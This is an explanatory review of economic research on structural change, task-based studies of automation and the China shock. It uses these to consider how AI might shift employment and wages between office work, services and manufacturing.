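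Bessen's main claim is that ε tends to fall as an industry matures. People put the first yards of cloth to uses they value highly, such as basic clothing, and later yards to uses they value less. While the price is too high for most uses, a price cut brings in many new purchases. Once the price is low enough for nearly all uses, further cuts add little demand. Employment therefore rises and then falls, even if productivity grows at the same rate throughout. This model reproduces the history of the three industries reasonably well.

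The early growth of textile jobs is hard to explain with productivity differences alone. Output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year in nineteenth-century cotton mills and steelworks, compared with 2.3 to 2.6 percent in corn, oat and wheat farming. If workers always moved toward the sector with slower productivity growth, they would have stayed on the farms. A fixed ranking of necessities and luxuries doesn't explain the growth in textile jobs either, since cloth behaved like a luxury in 1830 and like a necessity in 1980.

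Comin and colleagues can answer part of this objection. In their model, whether something is a luxury depends on what else people are buying, so manufactured goods can start as a luxury and become a necessity. They calculate that in 2000 manufactured goods were still a luxury for the average consumer in Tanzania but a necessity in the Netherlands. This change can make factory employment rise and then fall across the whole sector. The model explains the timing in individual industries less well. Employment in cars peaked almost a century after employment in textiles, and growth in each industry began with a particular invention: the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steel process in 1856, and Ford's assembly line in 1913.

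If office services follow the same pattern, AI could add jobs in some of them for a while. Many people who could use a lawyer or an accountant don't hire one because of the cost, but might if prices fell. In services where customers already buy about as much as they want, AI would cut jobs. Most people, for example, need only one tax return filed a year, even if the price falls. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, concludes that automation might not cause mass unemployment but may require workers to make disruptive moves into new industries and occupations.

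### Services that have become more productive

Baumol's prediction about retailing has not held up. He listed it among the activities with little scope for lasting productivity growth, despite self-service and supermarkets. In the Oman Observer's *The Quiet Revolution in Services* (2026), the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik reports that between 2000 and 2024 American output per hour of work grew by 2.9 percent a year in retail, 4.4 percent in wholesale trade, 3 percent in restaurants and other food service, and 2.1 percent in hotels and other accommodation. He puts the rate in manufacturing at 0.2 percent.

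Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg (2023) found in *The Industrial Revolution in Services* that American service companies increasingly operate in many local markets, and that the largest have grown mainly by opening in small and medium-sized cities. They argue that new technologies made this possible. A chain pays once for its software, training methods and logistics, and can then serve each additional customer at a lower cost. Princeton SPIA's *New Industrial Revolution Sparked by Technology* gives the example of a restaurant chain, which can quickly introduce a new menu item across the country and make it taste the same everywhere.

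The change has reached even hospitals, which seem resistant to automation. In slides about the research, Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg report that the share of hospital employment at single-location hospitals fell from 80 percent in 1977 to 28 percent in 2019. One chain, Steward Health Care, ran a remote intensive care unit in Massachusetts. Hospital chains show that local, face-to-face services can adopt some of the methods of large-scale industry, though being part of a chain doesn't prove that a hospital treats more patients per worker.

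These findings weaken the case that the Baumol effect explains recent job growth. If productivity now grows faster in retail and restaurants than in factories, and people still substitute only weakly between goods and services, the formula in Ngai and Pissarides implies that workers should be moving from those services back toward manufacturing. Instead, manufacturing's share of payroll jobs has kept falling. Income effects, imports, or slow productivity growth in health care and education could explain this, but Rodrik gives no productivity figures for those two sectors.

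Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg offer more encouraging evidence that services can improve without losing jobs. They report that employment grew rapidly in the industries undergoing this change. Chains reached customers in towns that had few competing suppliers, much as cheap cloth reached people who owned only one set of clothes. Retail may already be past this stage of job growth, since its employment has been flat for about a decade while its productivity kept rising.

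Rodrik warns that large chains and online platforms can keep the gains for themselves if they have enough power over employees and suppliers. He notes that pay and conditions for Uber drivers and Amazon warehouse workers have not improved much.

### If AI speeds up office work

Liu applied both mechanisms to AI in a single model. Its four sectors are agriculture, manufacturing, high-skill services and low-skill services. High-skill services are information technology, finance, and professional and technical work. All other services, including education and health care, are classed as low-skill because they are harder to trade and less digital. The "low-skill" label is misleading for some of these jobs.

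In the model, when AI raises productivity mainly in high-skill services, their share of employment eventually stops growing or falls, as manufacturing's did, and workers move from offices into low-skill services, which include schools, hospitals, shops and restaurants. People want more high-skill services as they get richer, but this adds fewer jobs than the higher productivity removes.

The projected gains in income are small. If AI makes productivity in high-skill services grow 50 percent faster, real income after 100 years is only 2.4 percent higher than without AI. If AI raises productivity growth in all four sectors, but most in high-skill services, income is 19 percent higher. These estimates depend on modest assumptions about AI, and much faster improvement would produce larger gains. The direction of the job shift is more informative than the size of the gains because it follows from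 the same forces that moved workers out of manufacturing.

### What the models take for granted

All these models assume that the growing sector needs workers. In the 100-worker example, 80 people end up in services because each unit of service takes one person's labor. Baumol could reasonably assume this in 1967, when he was writing about teachers and musicians. Bessen says explicitly that his textile model covers machines that help workers produce more, but not machines that replace them completely. If AI could provide the services by itself, a case economists study with models of full automation, higher spending on services would no longer have to create jobs.

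The models also assume that workers can move easily between sectors. Ngai and Pissarides assume free movement of both workers and capital. Baumol assumes only enough long-run movement to keep wages in the two sectors rising together. Liu acknowledges that treating workers as identical and freely mobile is unrealistic and explains little about inequality. In the 100-worker example, 30 people move from factory jobs to service jobs at the same wage, without retraining, moving to another city or going months without pay. These theories can therefore explain why a country's mix of jobs changed, but they can't show whether the people who lost factory jobs recovered.

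The models also don't test whether total employment will hold up, because they assume it does. Ngai and Pissarides divide a given workforce among the sectors, so the sectors' shares always add up to the whole workforce. In the model of Comin and colleagues, every household supplies a fixed amount of labor and finds work for all of it. Real employers might cut jobs or hours if productivity rose and people bought hardly anything more, but in these models someone always buys everything the workforce can produce.

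Demand also depends on who receives the extra income. Comin and colleagues treat the households within each country as identical when they model the whole economy, so all households gain together and buy more services. If most of the gains from AI went to people who own computing equipment or shares in AI companies, spending would depend on what those owners wanted to buy and how much they saved or invested. Displaced office workers might want more health care and restaurant meals but be unable to pay for them.

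The models' assumptions also largely determine the labor share. Comin and colleagues assume that workers in each sector always receive a fixed fraction of the sector's output, so the national labor share can change only when activity moves between sectors with different fractions. Liu leaves out capital, so workers receive all the income no matter how much AI can do.

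## Studies of tasks: did work move to where human thinking was scarce?

Theories of structural change assume that a growing service sector needs workers. Richard Baldwin argues that it needed them because services require thinking and computers could not think. Economists can test this by studying the tasks people do rather than the industries they work in. Their studies support Baldwin on professional and managerial jobs. But computers took over a good deal of mental work long before modern AI, and some jobs that need little formal expertise, such as cleaning and care, also grew.

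### What Baldwin's argument predicts

In Baldwin's account, where people work depends on which workers new technology helps. A worker with an electric drill can do as much as three workers with hand drills, so better drills have the same effect in Baldwin's model as adding manual workers. Industries that rely on manual work have to expand to employ them all. From 1870 to 1970 most new machines were tools of this kind, and they drew people into factories. After 1970 computers drew people into offices in the same way.

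The argument's boldest claim is that, until recently, any job involving any type of thinking needed a human. Baldwin calls the paper a draft, and the model deliberately leaves out how spending responds to prices. It also divides work into manual and mental tasks without testing whether that division is the one that mattered. If it was, mental work should have held up well against computers, and physical work should have declined.

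Baldwin's examples of protected work include flower arranging, which depends at least as much on sight and touch as on reasoning. If "thinking" covers everything a florist does, it covers nearly everything machines couldn't do, and the claim becomes almost impossible to disprove. Task studies help because they break "thinking" into parts.

### Computers took over work with explicit rules

The best-known of these studies, Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), is about what computers can do. It begins with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions punched into cards. One surviving program, for a silk portrait of Jacquard, uses more than 10,000 cards. Computers in 2003 were far faster, but a programmer still had to spell out every step. Programmers could do this for moving a windshield into place on an assembly line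 or checking the temperature of a steel finishing line, but not for driving through city traffic or reading a scrawled check, because nobody could write down how people do these things.

To measure tasks, they used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government handbook in which Labor Department examiners rated more than 12,000 occupations after visiting workplaces. They chose five of the ratings and matched them to census and survey records of who worked in each occupation from 1960 to 1998. The scores are percentiles of the 1960 distribution, so the average for each kind of task was 50 in 1960.

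| Kind of task | Rating used to measure it | Change in average score, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning activities | +11.5 |
| Nonroutine analytic | Quantitative reasoning | +6.8 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Nonroutine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | Fell, but more slowly than in the 1960s |

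The growth in management and quantitative reasoning fits Baldwin's argument. The decline in routine tasks does not, because routine mental work declined twice as much as routine manual work. Bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators worked mainly with information, and computers took over much of their calculating and coordinating. A task's decline depended more on whether someone could write down the rules for it than on whether it was mental or physical.

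The timing also suggests that computers contributed to the shift away from routine work. Within industries, the shift was small in the 1960s and sped up in each later decade, and it was concentrated in industries that computerized quickly. Industries with more routine work in 1960 also tended to adopt computers faster. For an industry whose share of routine work was 10 percentage points higher than another's, the model predicts that the share of workers using computers would be about 13 points higher by 1997. But routine work explained only a tenth of the variation in computer use across industries, so much else affected adoption.

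Rising education does not explain the pattern either, since tasks changed in the same direction among workers at every level of schooling. Autor and colleagues calculated that the change in tasks accounts for about 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand toward college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. A secretary in 1998, for example, might have done very different tasks from a secretary in 1970.

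The ratings are rough. Finger dexterity is a questionable measure of routine work, since surgeons need it too. The handbook's examiners also sampled service occupations thinly, which is a serious weakness when the data are used to explain why services grew.

### Mental work lost its protection around the 1960s

A longer record shows that technology used to help mental work more than it does now. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) compared American patents with descriptions of job tasks going back to 1850. No official task descriptions exist for most of that period, so they had a language model with web search write about 14 for each occupation in each decade. They counted a task as exposed to a patent if the two texts were more alike than 95 percent of patent and task pairs from around that time. They checked whether occupations with more exposed tasks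 grew more slowly.

On average, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another grew by 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade. The gap was smaller when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, which fits the idea that people can spend the time they save on the rest of the job. Accountants still have plenty to do when a machine handles their expense reports, unlike telephone operators after exchanges became automatic.

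The results differed by type of task:

- **Manual tasks:** exposed occupations lost ground in both halves of the record, 1910 to 1970 and 1960 to 2020.
- **Cognitive tasks:** exposed occupations gained ground from 1910 to 1970 but lost it from 1960 to 2020.
- **Interpersonal tasks:** exposure had no consistent link to employment in either period.

Two examples from the patents show how the effect on mental work could have changed. An early twentieth-century patent for a calculating machine matched the accountant's task of preparing financial statements, and the machine plausibly made accountants more useful. Late in the century, patents for e-commerce systems matched the work of billing clerks, which software could do by itself.

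Baldwin's argument therefore fits the period before computers better than the period it is meant to explain. White-collar work as a whole kept growing after 1970, but technology was already replacing some of it. Bryan Seegmiller, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that the shift toward replacing white-collar work is "a 50-year trend in the making."

A language model's account of what a clerk did in 1910 may be wrong, although the model's descriptions resemble the official ones for the decades in which both exist. A bigger limitation is that the study compares occupations with each other, so it can show that exposed occupations grew less than others, but not whether technology raised or lowered employment overall.

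Liu and colleagues used a simulation, not the historical record, to forecast that AI will shift relative demand back toward blue-collar jobs, which tend to be lower-paid and more male. They assume that AI can do any cognitive task that takes less than a year to prepare for, and that tasks needing one to five years are half exposed. They also assume that AI gets about 14 percent cheaper each year, as computers did between 1984 and 2015. AI can already do some work that takes people much longer than five years to learn, so the simulation may understate the pressure on highly trained workers.

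### New kinds of work

Lists of job titles are another way to see where human ability stayed valuable. When people write an unfamiliar occupation on their census form, the Census Bureau's coders can propose adding it to an internal index. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and discarded titles that only reworded old ones. Mental-health counselors entered the index in 1970, artificial intelligence specialists and fingernail technicians in 2000, and wind turbine technicians and sommeliers in 2010.

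About 60 percent of Americans working in 2018 had job titles that were not in the index in 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers. This fits the idea that work moved toward expert thinking, and it shows why forecasts based on a fixed list of jobs tend to be too gloomy.

The 60 percent figure is an estimate, because the Census Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. If 30 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, Autor and colleagues assume that about 30 percent of its workers hold a new title. In the 1940 census, where they could check this, occupations with more new titles did have more people in new work, but the number rose less than one for one.

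The kinds of new work have also changed since 1980. In the four decades before that, new job titles appeared in much the same mix of occupations as existing jobs, including factory and clerical work. After 1980, new middle-paid work became scarcer. College graduates instead found new work in the professions, while people with no more than a high school diploma found it mostly in low-paid personal and health services.

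Only some kinds of technology created new work. Autor and colleagues sorted patents into those that resembled what an occupation produces and those that resembled the tasks its workers do. A 1999 patent for repairing fingernails is in the first group because it gives nail technicians another service to sell. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine is in the second. Inventions that improved what workers could offer led to new job titles and more jobs, while inventions that did the workers' tasks reduced employment and produced no new titles. To test whether the inventions caused these changes, the researchers used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict which later patents would appear.

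Job losses from automation seem to have grown since 1980, while job gains from inventions that create new work have not. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too imprecise to settle this. If the pattern is real, the process that replaced lost factory and office work was already weakening before generative AI.

Low-paid personal services are an exception to this account, since few inventions have made workers in those jobs more productive. Autor and colleagues attribute some of the new job titles in these services to changes in the population. Demand for care rises as a population ages, even if no one invents a better way to provide it.

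### Cleaning, cooking and care

The growth of low-paid services is the main evidence against the claim that work moved to where human thinking was scarce. Autor and Dorn (2013), in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs*, studied this growth between 1980 and 2005 alongside job polarization, in which high-paid and low-paid occupations grow while middle-paid ones shrink. They argue that computers replaced routine production work but could not easily replace services such as cleaning and cooking. People without degrees who might once have worked in factories took service jobs instead.

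The patent data show the same pattern over a longer period. From 1910 to 2020, low-paid services grew by about 1.7 percent a year relative to middle-paid manual jobs in production, transportation and construction. Liu and colleagues estimate that technology explains roughly half of this gap. After 1980 the gap widened to 2.5 percent a year, and they attribute nearly two thirds of it to technology.

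Machines could weld a car but not clean a hotel room. In a 2003 study, Autor and colleagues offer an explanation from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, that controlling the surroundings can make up for a machine's lack of flexibility. A factory can deliver each car to the same spot at the same angle, so the robot hardly needs to see. A housekeeper finds every room in a different state and has to tell a guest's belongings from trash, then pick up objects of all shapes without breaking them. Cooks judge food by how it looks, smells and feels. Home health aides need these abilities too, and they have to be in the room when a patient loses balance, so an employer cannot move the job to another country.

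The jobs survived because machines couldn't do these things, but they pay little because most adults can do them without much training. Baldwin's argument concerns abilities that are scarce among machines, which helps explain why there was work at all. For displaced workers to earn what they did before, their new jobs must also require abilities that are scarce among people.

Physical work that was hard to automate did not always grow, either. Jobs that relied heavily on coordination of eye, hand and foot declined as a share of employment in every decade from 1960 to 1998, although computers had little direct effect on them. A machine can also replace a worker without copying what the worker does. Cash machines took over many of a bank teller's duties even though they could not hold a conversation. In their study of new titles, Autor and colleagues matched a wash-and-wear coat to laundry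 and dry-cleaning work. The coat does no cleaning itself, but it reduces the need for it. Growth in low-paid service jobs has also stalled since about 2010, as Deming, Ong and Summers found, so even work that resisted automation for decades may not absorb many displaced office workers.

### Demand for cognitive skill after 2000

If a scarcity of human thinking was drawing people into services, demand for that thinking should have kept rising as computers took over more of the simple work. The economists Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued in 2016 that demand had instead weakened. They found that employment in occupations requiring a lot of cognitive skill grew slowly in the 2000s. To explain this, they suggested that employers needed many skilled people while adopting information technology, and fewer once it had matured.

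This would suggest that the growth of skilled office work was temporary, like a construction boom, rather than a permanent result of humans being better thinkers. Separate research gives some support to the idea that cognitive skill lost value. The economists Gonzalo Castex and Evgenia Dechter found that scoring well on cognitive tests raised pay by less in the 2000s than in the 1980s.

David Deming, who helped create the churn index, looked at the same group of occupations in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) and found the weakness only in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Those jobs fell by 0.12 percentage points as a share of the workforce between 2000 and 2012, after rising by 1.33 points over the previous two decades. All other cognitive occupations together gained 2.87 points, more than the 1.99 points they gained in the 1990s. The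 fastest-growing jobs included those in management, teaching, nursing and law, which all involve dealing with people for much of the day.

The pattern goes back further. From 1980 to 2012, jobs that require a lot of social interaction grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of all jobs, while jobs that require a lot of mathematics but less interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Jobs that require both did especially well. Deming explains this with a model in which coworkers trade tasks, much as countries trade goods, so that each does what they are best at. Trading tasks takes coordination, which good social skills make easier. Those skills are worth more in jobs with varied, unpredictable tasks, because there is more to gain from dividing the work.

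Deming also compared two groups of Americans at ages 25 to 33, one that entered the labor market in the mid-1980s and one that entered in the mid-2000s. Social skills predicted pay and full-time work significantly better in the later group, even after accounting for rising education. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, used the same surveys and found that the increase in predictive power was largely confined to college-educated workers. Better social skills may therefore not have helped a laid-off machinist without a degree much.

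Deming's reply shows that thinking still had value after 2000, but it also narrows Baldwin's claim. The cognitive jobs that grew fastest combined reasoning with personal contact, so we can't tell from their growth how much reasoning would have been worth without the contact. Technical work also recovered later, mostly because of software, so one decade's growth in a kind of mental work is a poor basis for predicting the next decade's.

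### Three abilities behind "thinking"

What Baldwin calls thinking bundles together at least three abilities, each scarce for its own reason.

Expert reasoning, such as diagnosing an illness or drafting a contract, was hard for computers because it involves judgment that experts cannot fully explain. Few people could do it either, because it takes years to learn. Together, these limits kept employment and pay high for this work.

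Everyday perception and movement were hard for computers because no one could write rules for seeing and handling unfamiliar objects, but these skills were never scarce among people. Jobs that depended on them grew when customers wanted more of the services those jobs provided, though the pay was low.

Dealing with people was difficult to program because much of it is guessing what someone else thinks or feels. People differ in how well they do this, and the skill seems to pay best when combined with education. Physical presence matters too, since a patient may need someone to notice a change in expression and take hold of an arm. Some customers may also prefer a person, whatever machines can do.

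Most jobs mix these abilities. A nurse may calculate a dose, insert a needle and calm a frightened child within a few minutes. AI now does much expert reasoning well but handles unfamiliar physical surroundings far less reliably. It can hold a conversation, but it can't be physically present. If AI took over the calculations, hospitals would still need nurses, but nurses' pay might rise or fall.

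The historical record therefore supports a narrower claim than Baldwin's, that people moved toward tasks that machines could not do and customers would pay for. Expert reasoning was a large part of this and probably the best-paid part. Many workers without professional training, including many who might otherwise have worked in factories, found jobs that relied mainly on the other two abilities. This is somewhat reassuring about whether people would have work if AI made reasoning cheap, but much less reassuring about how well that work would pay.

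### Why losing easy tasks and losing hard tasks have opposite effects

Autor and Thompson's framework offers a way to think about the nurse's pay. It explains why, after computers arrived, accounting clerks became fewer but better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid. The usual view is that automation reduces demand for workers, which lowers both employment and wages. Autor and Thompson add that automation also changes who is qualified to do the job.

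An imaginary accounting office has ten clerks. Four can sort out accounts that don't balance, and six can only file papers and add up figures. When software takes over the filing and adding, the six have little left to do, and the office employs fewer clerks. Anyone it hires after that has to be able to do the difficult work, and since fewer people can, it has to pay more.

In warehouses, inventory systems and handheld scanners took over the hard part of the job instead. More people then qualified for the work, so employers could hire more workers at lower pay.

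Other factors complicate both examples. Average pay in the accounting office would rise even if nobody got a raise, because the six lower-paid clerks had left. Warehouse employment also grew because people bought more online, which would have happened with or without the scanners. Higher demand alone should have raised warehouse wages, but they fell, which suggests that easier entry into the job played a part.

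Autor and Thompson measured expertise across their 303 occupations by the words in each occupation's task descriptions, assuming that expert work needs rarer, more specialized vocabulary. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid 16 to 31 percent more, even after accounting for education. When an occupation's own score rose by that amount, its wages rose by about 18 percent and its employment tended to fall. Separately from any change in expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to lose both jobs and pay, as the usual view predicts.

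Vocabulary is a clever measure, but it probably misses some kinds of skill. The task "calm the patient" is described in common words, but it can be one of the hardest parts of a nurse's job. So the framework may work better for expert reasoning than for physical or interpersonal work.

The same task can be easy in one job and hard in another. Autor and Thompson expect AI coding tools to help senior software engineers, who find basic programming a chore, but to lower pay for junior engineers, who rely on it as their main skill. In health care, AI that can diagnose complex conditions might lower doctors' pay and raise nurse practitioners' pay, if the law lets them do more of the work.

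Technology can also make an occupation simpler at first and more technical later. Amazon's inventory systems made warehouse work simpler and easier to enter. The company now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, which would take over much of the simple physical work that the earlier software left to people. The New York Times, which Autor and Thompson quote, reported that the remaining jobs could become more technical, better paid and scarcer. The higher pay would do little for the order pickers who lost their jobs.

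The framework applies only while people still have some tasks left to do. Skilled blowers made window glass until the cylinder machine replaced hand blowing within a generation in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Liu and colleagues cite a historical study that found that blowers' and gatherers' wages fell by 40 percent and several skilled trades disappeared. The blowers' expertise was physical, and it was scarce until a machine could do the work.

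Older workers have generally lost most from changes like this. Liu and colleagues followed people in exposed occupations for ten years and compared them with people of the same age in less exposed ones. In their simplest estimates, the number still in the occupation fell by about 11 percent per standard deviation of exposure among those who started the decade aged 46 to 65, about 7 percent among those aged 26 to 45, and about 2 percent among those aged 16 to 25. The last figure is too small to distinguish from no effect. The census figures don't show whether the people who left found other work or stopped working.

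## Studies of places and workers that lost factory jobs

The best evidence on what happens to workers and towns that lose factory jobs comes from the China shock, the loss of US jobs to rapidly growing Chinese imports, mainly from the 1990s to about 2010. Chinese competition arrived quickly and hit some towns much harder than others, so economists can estimate its effects by comparing those towns. Imports moved the work abroad instead of automating it, but the China shock still shows how workers and places cope when local employers stop needing their labor.

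### Measuring a town's exposure to Chinese imports

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. A commuting zone is a group of counties within which most people both live and work, so it serves as a local labor market. No one records which town loses business to an imported chair, so they estimated each zone's exposure from what its factories made:

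1. For each of 397 manufacturing industries, they calculated how much US imports from China had grown.
2. They divided that growth among the commuting zones according to each zone's share of the industry's US workers.
3. For each zone, they added up the amounts from all industries and divided by the number of people employed there.

As a formula:

exposure = sum over industries of (zone's share of US jobs in the industry × growth in US imports) ÷ total jobs in the zone

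If furniture imports rise by $5 billion, a zone with 4 percent of the country's furniture workers is assigned $200 million of the increase. That adds $2,000 per worker to the zone's exposure if it has 100,000 jobs, but only $200 if it has a million.

Exposure to Chinese imports in the median zone grew by $890 per worker in the 1990s and then at a rate of $2,110 per decade from 2000 to 2007. Among large zones, San Jose and Providence were the most exposed, while Washington, New Orleans and Orlando were the least. The amount of manufacturing in a zone explains less than a quarter of the differences in exposure. Most of the differences come from which goods each zone made, since China competed hard in toys, shoes and furniture but much less in many other goods. Autor and colleagues also adjusted for manufacturing's share of local jobs, so in effect they compared zones that had similar shares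 of factory workers but made different goods.

Imports can also grow for reasons that have nothing to do with China. If Americans suddenly want more electronics, imports and US production may rise together, which makes imports look less harmful than they are. Autor and colleagues therefore looked at Chinese exports to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. When Chinese toys sell better in all of these countries at once, the most likely cause is a change in China, such as market reforms or its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. They used these exports to predict how much each US zone's exposure would grow, and estimated the effect of that predicted growth alone.

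In the raw data, an extra $1,000 of imports per worker goes with a fall of 0.17 percentage points in the share of working-age people who have factory jobs. The fall is 0.60 points when the estimate uses only the predicted part of imports. Some of the gap reflects measurement error in the raw comparison, and the rest reflects changes in American demand.

The method could still mislead if the same change hit every rich country at once. For example, automation might have weakened labor-intensive industries throughout the rich world and left them open to Chinese competition. Autor and colleagues could not rule this out, but they found little sign that the zones that later faced heavy competition had already been losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s.

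### Jobs, pay, benefits and migration

The table shows the effect on a commuting zone, over ten years, of each additional $1,000 in Chinese imports per worker.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs | −0.60 percentage points |
| Share with other jobs | −0.18 points (too small to distinguish from zero) |
| Share unemployed | +0.22 points |
| Share neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 points |
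| Average weekly pay | −0.8 percent |
| Yearly household income per working-age adult | −$493 |
| Yearly government benefits per resident | +$58 |
| Working-age population | No clear change |

About three quarters of the fall in employment came from people leaving the labor force, so most of it would not have shown up in the unemployment rate. The share of people with jobs fell by 1.11 percentage points among those who had never attended college and by 0.42 points among those who had.

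Pay fell outside manufacturing but not clearly within it. Laid-off factory workers competed for jobs in shops and restaurants and spent less there, both of which would push down pay. Average factory pay may have held up because the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first.

Government benefits replaced only a small part of the lost income. About one in ten of the people who lost employment ended up on federal disability insurance, which most recipients keep until they retire or die. For each $1,000 of exposure, disability payments rose by $8.40 per resident, while payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal program for workers who lose their jobs to imports, rose by 23 cents.

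*You Autor Know* (2025), from AEI, a think tank generally favorable to free trade, applies these estimates to two imaginary zones, each with 200,000 working-age people, 20,000 of them in factories. By 2007, the zone near the top of the exposure ranking would have about 2,700 fewer factory workers than the one near the bottom. That difference is about one in seven factory workers, but AEI considers it too small to explain a populist backlash on its own because it amounts to 14 of every 1,000 working-age people.

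In the estimates with full adjustments, hardly anyone moved to places with more jobs. Economists had expected displaced workers to do so, which would have spread the losses thinly across the country.

### How long the damage lasted

The damage from Chinese imports continued long after import growth leveled off. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) report in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* that China supplied 23.4 percent of US manufacturing imports in 2010 and 23.6 percent in 2018. Yet in 2019, zones more exposed to these imports still had lower employment rates and incomes than less exposed zones, and had lost more of their factory jobs. Autor and colleagues estimate that 86 percent of the lost factory employment showed up as a lower overall employment rate, so other industries had made up for very little of it. Population fell only among immigrants and US-born adults aged 25 to 39.

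The harm extended beyond work. Exposed places had more single parenthood, more child poverty and more deaths from drugs and alcohol. House prices and tax revenues also fell, leaving local governments with less money for services just as more residents needed help.

Places with many college graduates eventually more than made up their employment losses, while places with few did not. In 33 of the 38 commuting zones that Autor and colleagues estimate lost the most, fewer than one in five working-age people had a college education. Most of these zones also depended heavily on manufacturing, and some had specialized in a narrow range of products, which left them with little other work when one industry declined.

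Local shocks other than foreign competition have also done lasting damage to employment. Coal-mining areas still had depressed employment more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980, and the areas that suffered most in the 2007 to 2009 recession still had lower employment rates ten years after it ended.

Import competition doesn't always lower an area's employment rate. Imports of Japanese cars and other durable goods surged between 1975 and 1985, but researchers have found no overall effect on employment rates in the commuting zones that competed with them. Those zones were richer and better educated than those that later competed with Chinese imports. However, economists Mary Kate Batistich and Timothy Bond found that Black workers in the exposed areas lost jobs while white workers gained them.

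### Industrial robots

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) used much the same method to study automation directly. They counted only industrial robots, such as the programmable arms that weld and paint cars. For each industry, they measured how many robots European factories had added per thousand workers, then assigned robots to American commuting zones according to what the zones produced. Using European factories, which had adopted robots earlier, served the same purpose as using other countries' imports from China. It helped separate advances in robotics from whatever was happening to American companies.

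"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. American employers added roughly that many robots between 1993 and 2007, which implies a loss of about 400,000 jobs. Most estimates of the jobs lost to Chinese imports are higher, largely because employers still had few robots.

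The study of Chinese imports also contains some evidence on automation. After accounting for imports, Autor and colleagues found that the share of working-age people in manufacturing fell by about a quarter of a percentage point more over a decade in zones where routine occupations made up one percentage point more of employment. Imports and automation were therefore reducing factory work at the same time, but often in different places.

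Robots are a closer analogy to AI than imports are, because a machine takes over the job rather than a foreign worker. But a welding robot does only a few kinds of work, so people who lost jobs to it could, at least in principle, look for almost any other kind. The study therefore shows that automation can lower employment and wages even when machines can't replace most human abilities.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's results also show why local job losses are a poor guide to national ones. Each additional robot reduced employment by about six jobs in its own commuting zone but by only about 3.3 in the country as a whole, because robots made goods cheaper, which helped buyers and employers elsewhere.

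### How many factory jobs did China cost?

Comparisons between places measure how much worse one did than another, so they leave out any effect common to both. In each row of this invented example, the exposed town does worse than the sheltered one by 1,000 jobs.

| What imports do | Exposed town | Sheltered town | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only the exposed town | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
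| Also supply cheap parts that help the sheltered town | −600 | +400 | −200 |
| Also weaken spending in both towns | −1,500 | −500 | −2,000 |

Economists can't distinguish these cases from the comparison alone. To get a national figure, they have to make an assumption about the sheltered towns, and the simplest is that those towns were unaffected.

Autor and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2013 but thought the national total had probably fallen. Between 1991 and 2007, US imports from China rose from $26 billion to $330 billion a year, while exports to China rose only from about $10 billion to $57 billion. Export industries were therefore not growing nearly enough to absorb the workers other factories were laying off.

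On that basis they estimated that Chinese competition eliminated 1.53 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, about a fifth of the decline in manufacturing's share of the working-age population. This estimate counts only the import growth they trace to changes in China. Applying the same effect to all of the growth in Chinese imports would account for 44 percent of the decline.

Their 2021 study gives a much larger figure for 2001 to 2019, attributing to China 59.3 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment relative to the working-age population. That ratio dropped by 2.68 percentage points, of which Autor and colleagues attribute 1.59 to China. People sometimes misquote the 59.3 percent as a share of factory jobs lost, but the ratio also falls when the population grows and factories don't hire, even if nobody loses a job. In a second set of data, the China share was 50.9 percent.

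Roughly 180 million Americans were of working age at the start of the period, so 1.59 points would be nearly 3 million jobs. Most other estimates are lower. *AI versus the China Shock*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, gives a range of 1 million to 2 million, including jobs at suppliers and customers of the affected factories. MIT's *Q&A* with Autor gives 1 million manufacturing jobs and 2.4 million jobs overall by 2011.

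Some economists think that even the comparisons between places overstate the damage. AEI collects several of their studies:

- Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel changed the statistical method and found an effect on manufacturing employment 55 percent smaller than the 2013 estimate.
- Bloom and colleagues found that the effect shrank by 58 percent when they used only 1997 to 2007, years with better data on employers. They also found that growth in other industries more than made up for the lost factory jobs in exposed zones.
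- Wang and colleagues found that cheaper Chinese parts and equipment helped other employers enough to raise total employment.
- Feenstra, Ma and Xu found that growth in US exports to the world as a whole, though not in exports to China, went with more manufacturing jobs and may have offset much of the loss. Their estimates are imprecise.

AEI adds that if China had never opened its economy, Vietnam and other low-wage countries might have sold Americans many of the same goods. This is a reasonable objection to blaming China for a particular number of job losses, but it makes little difference to a furniture worker who would have lost the job either way.

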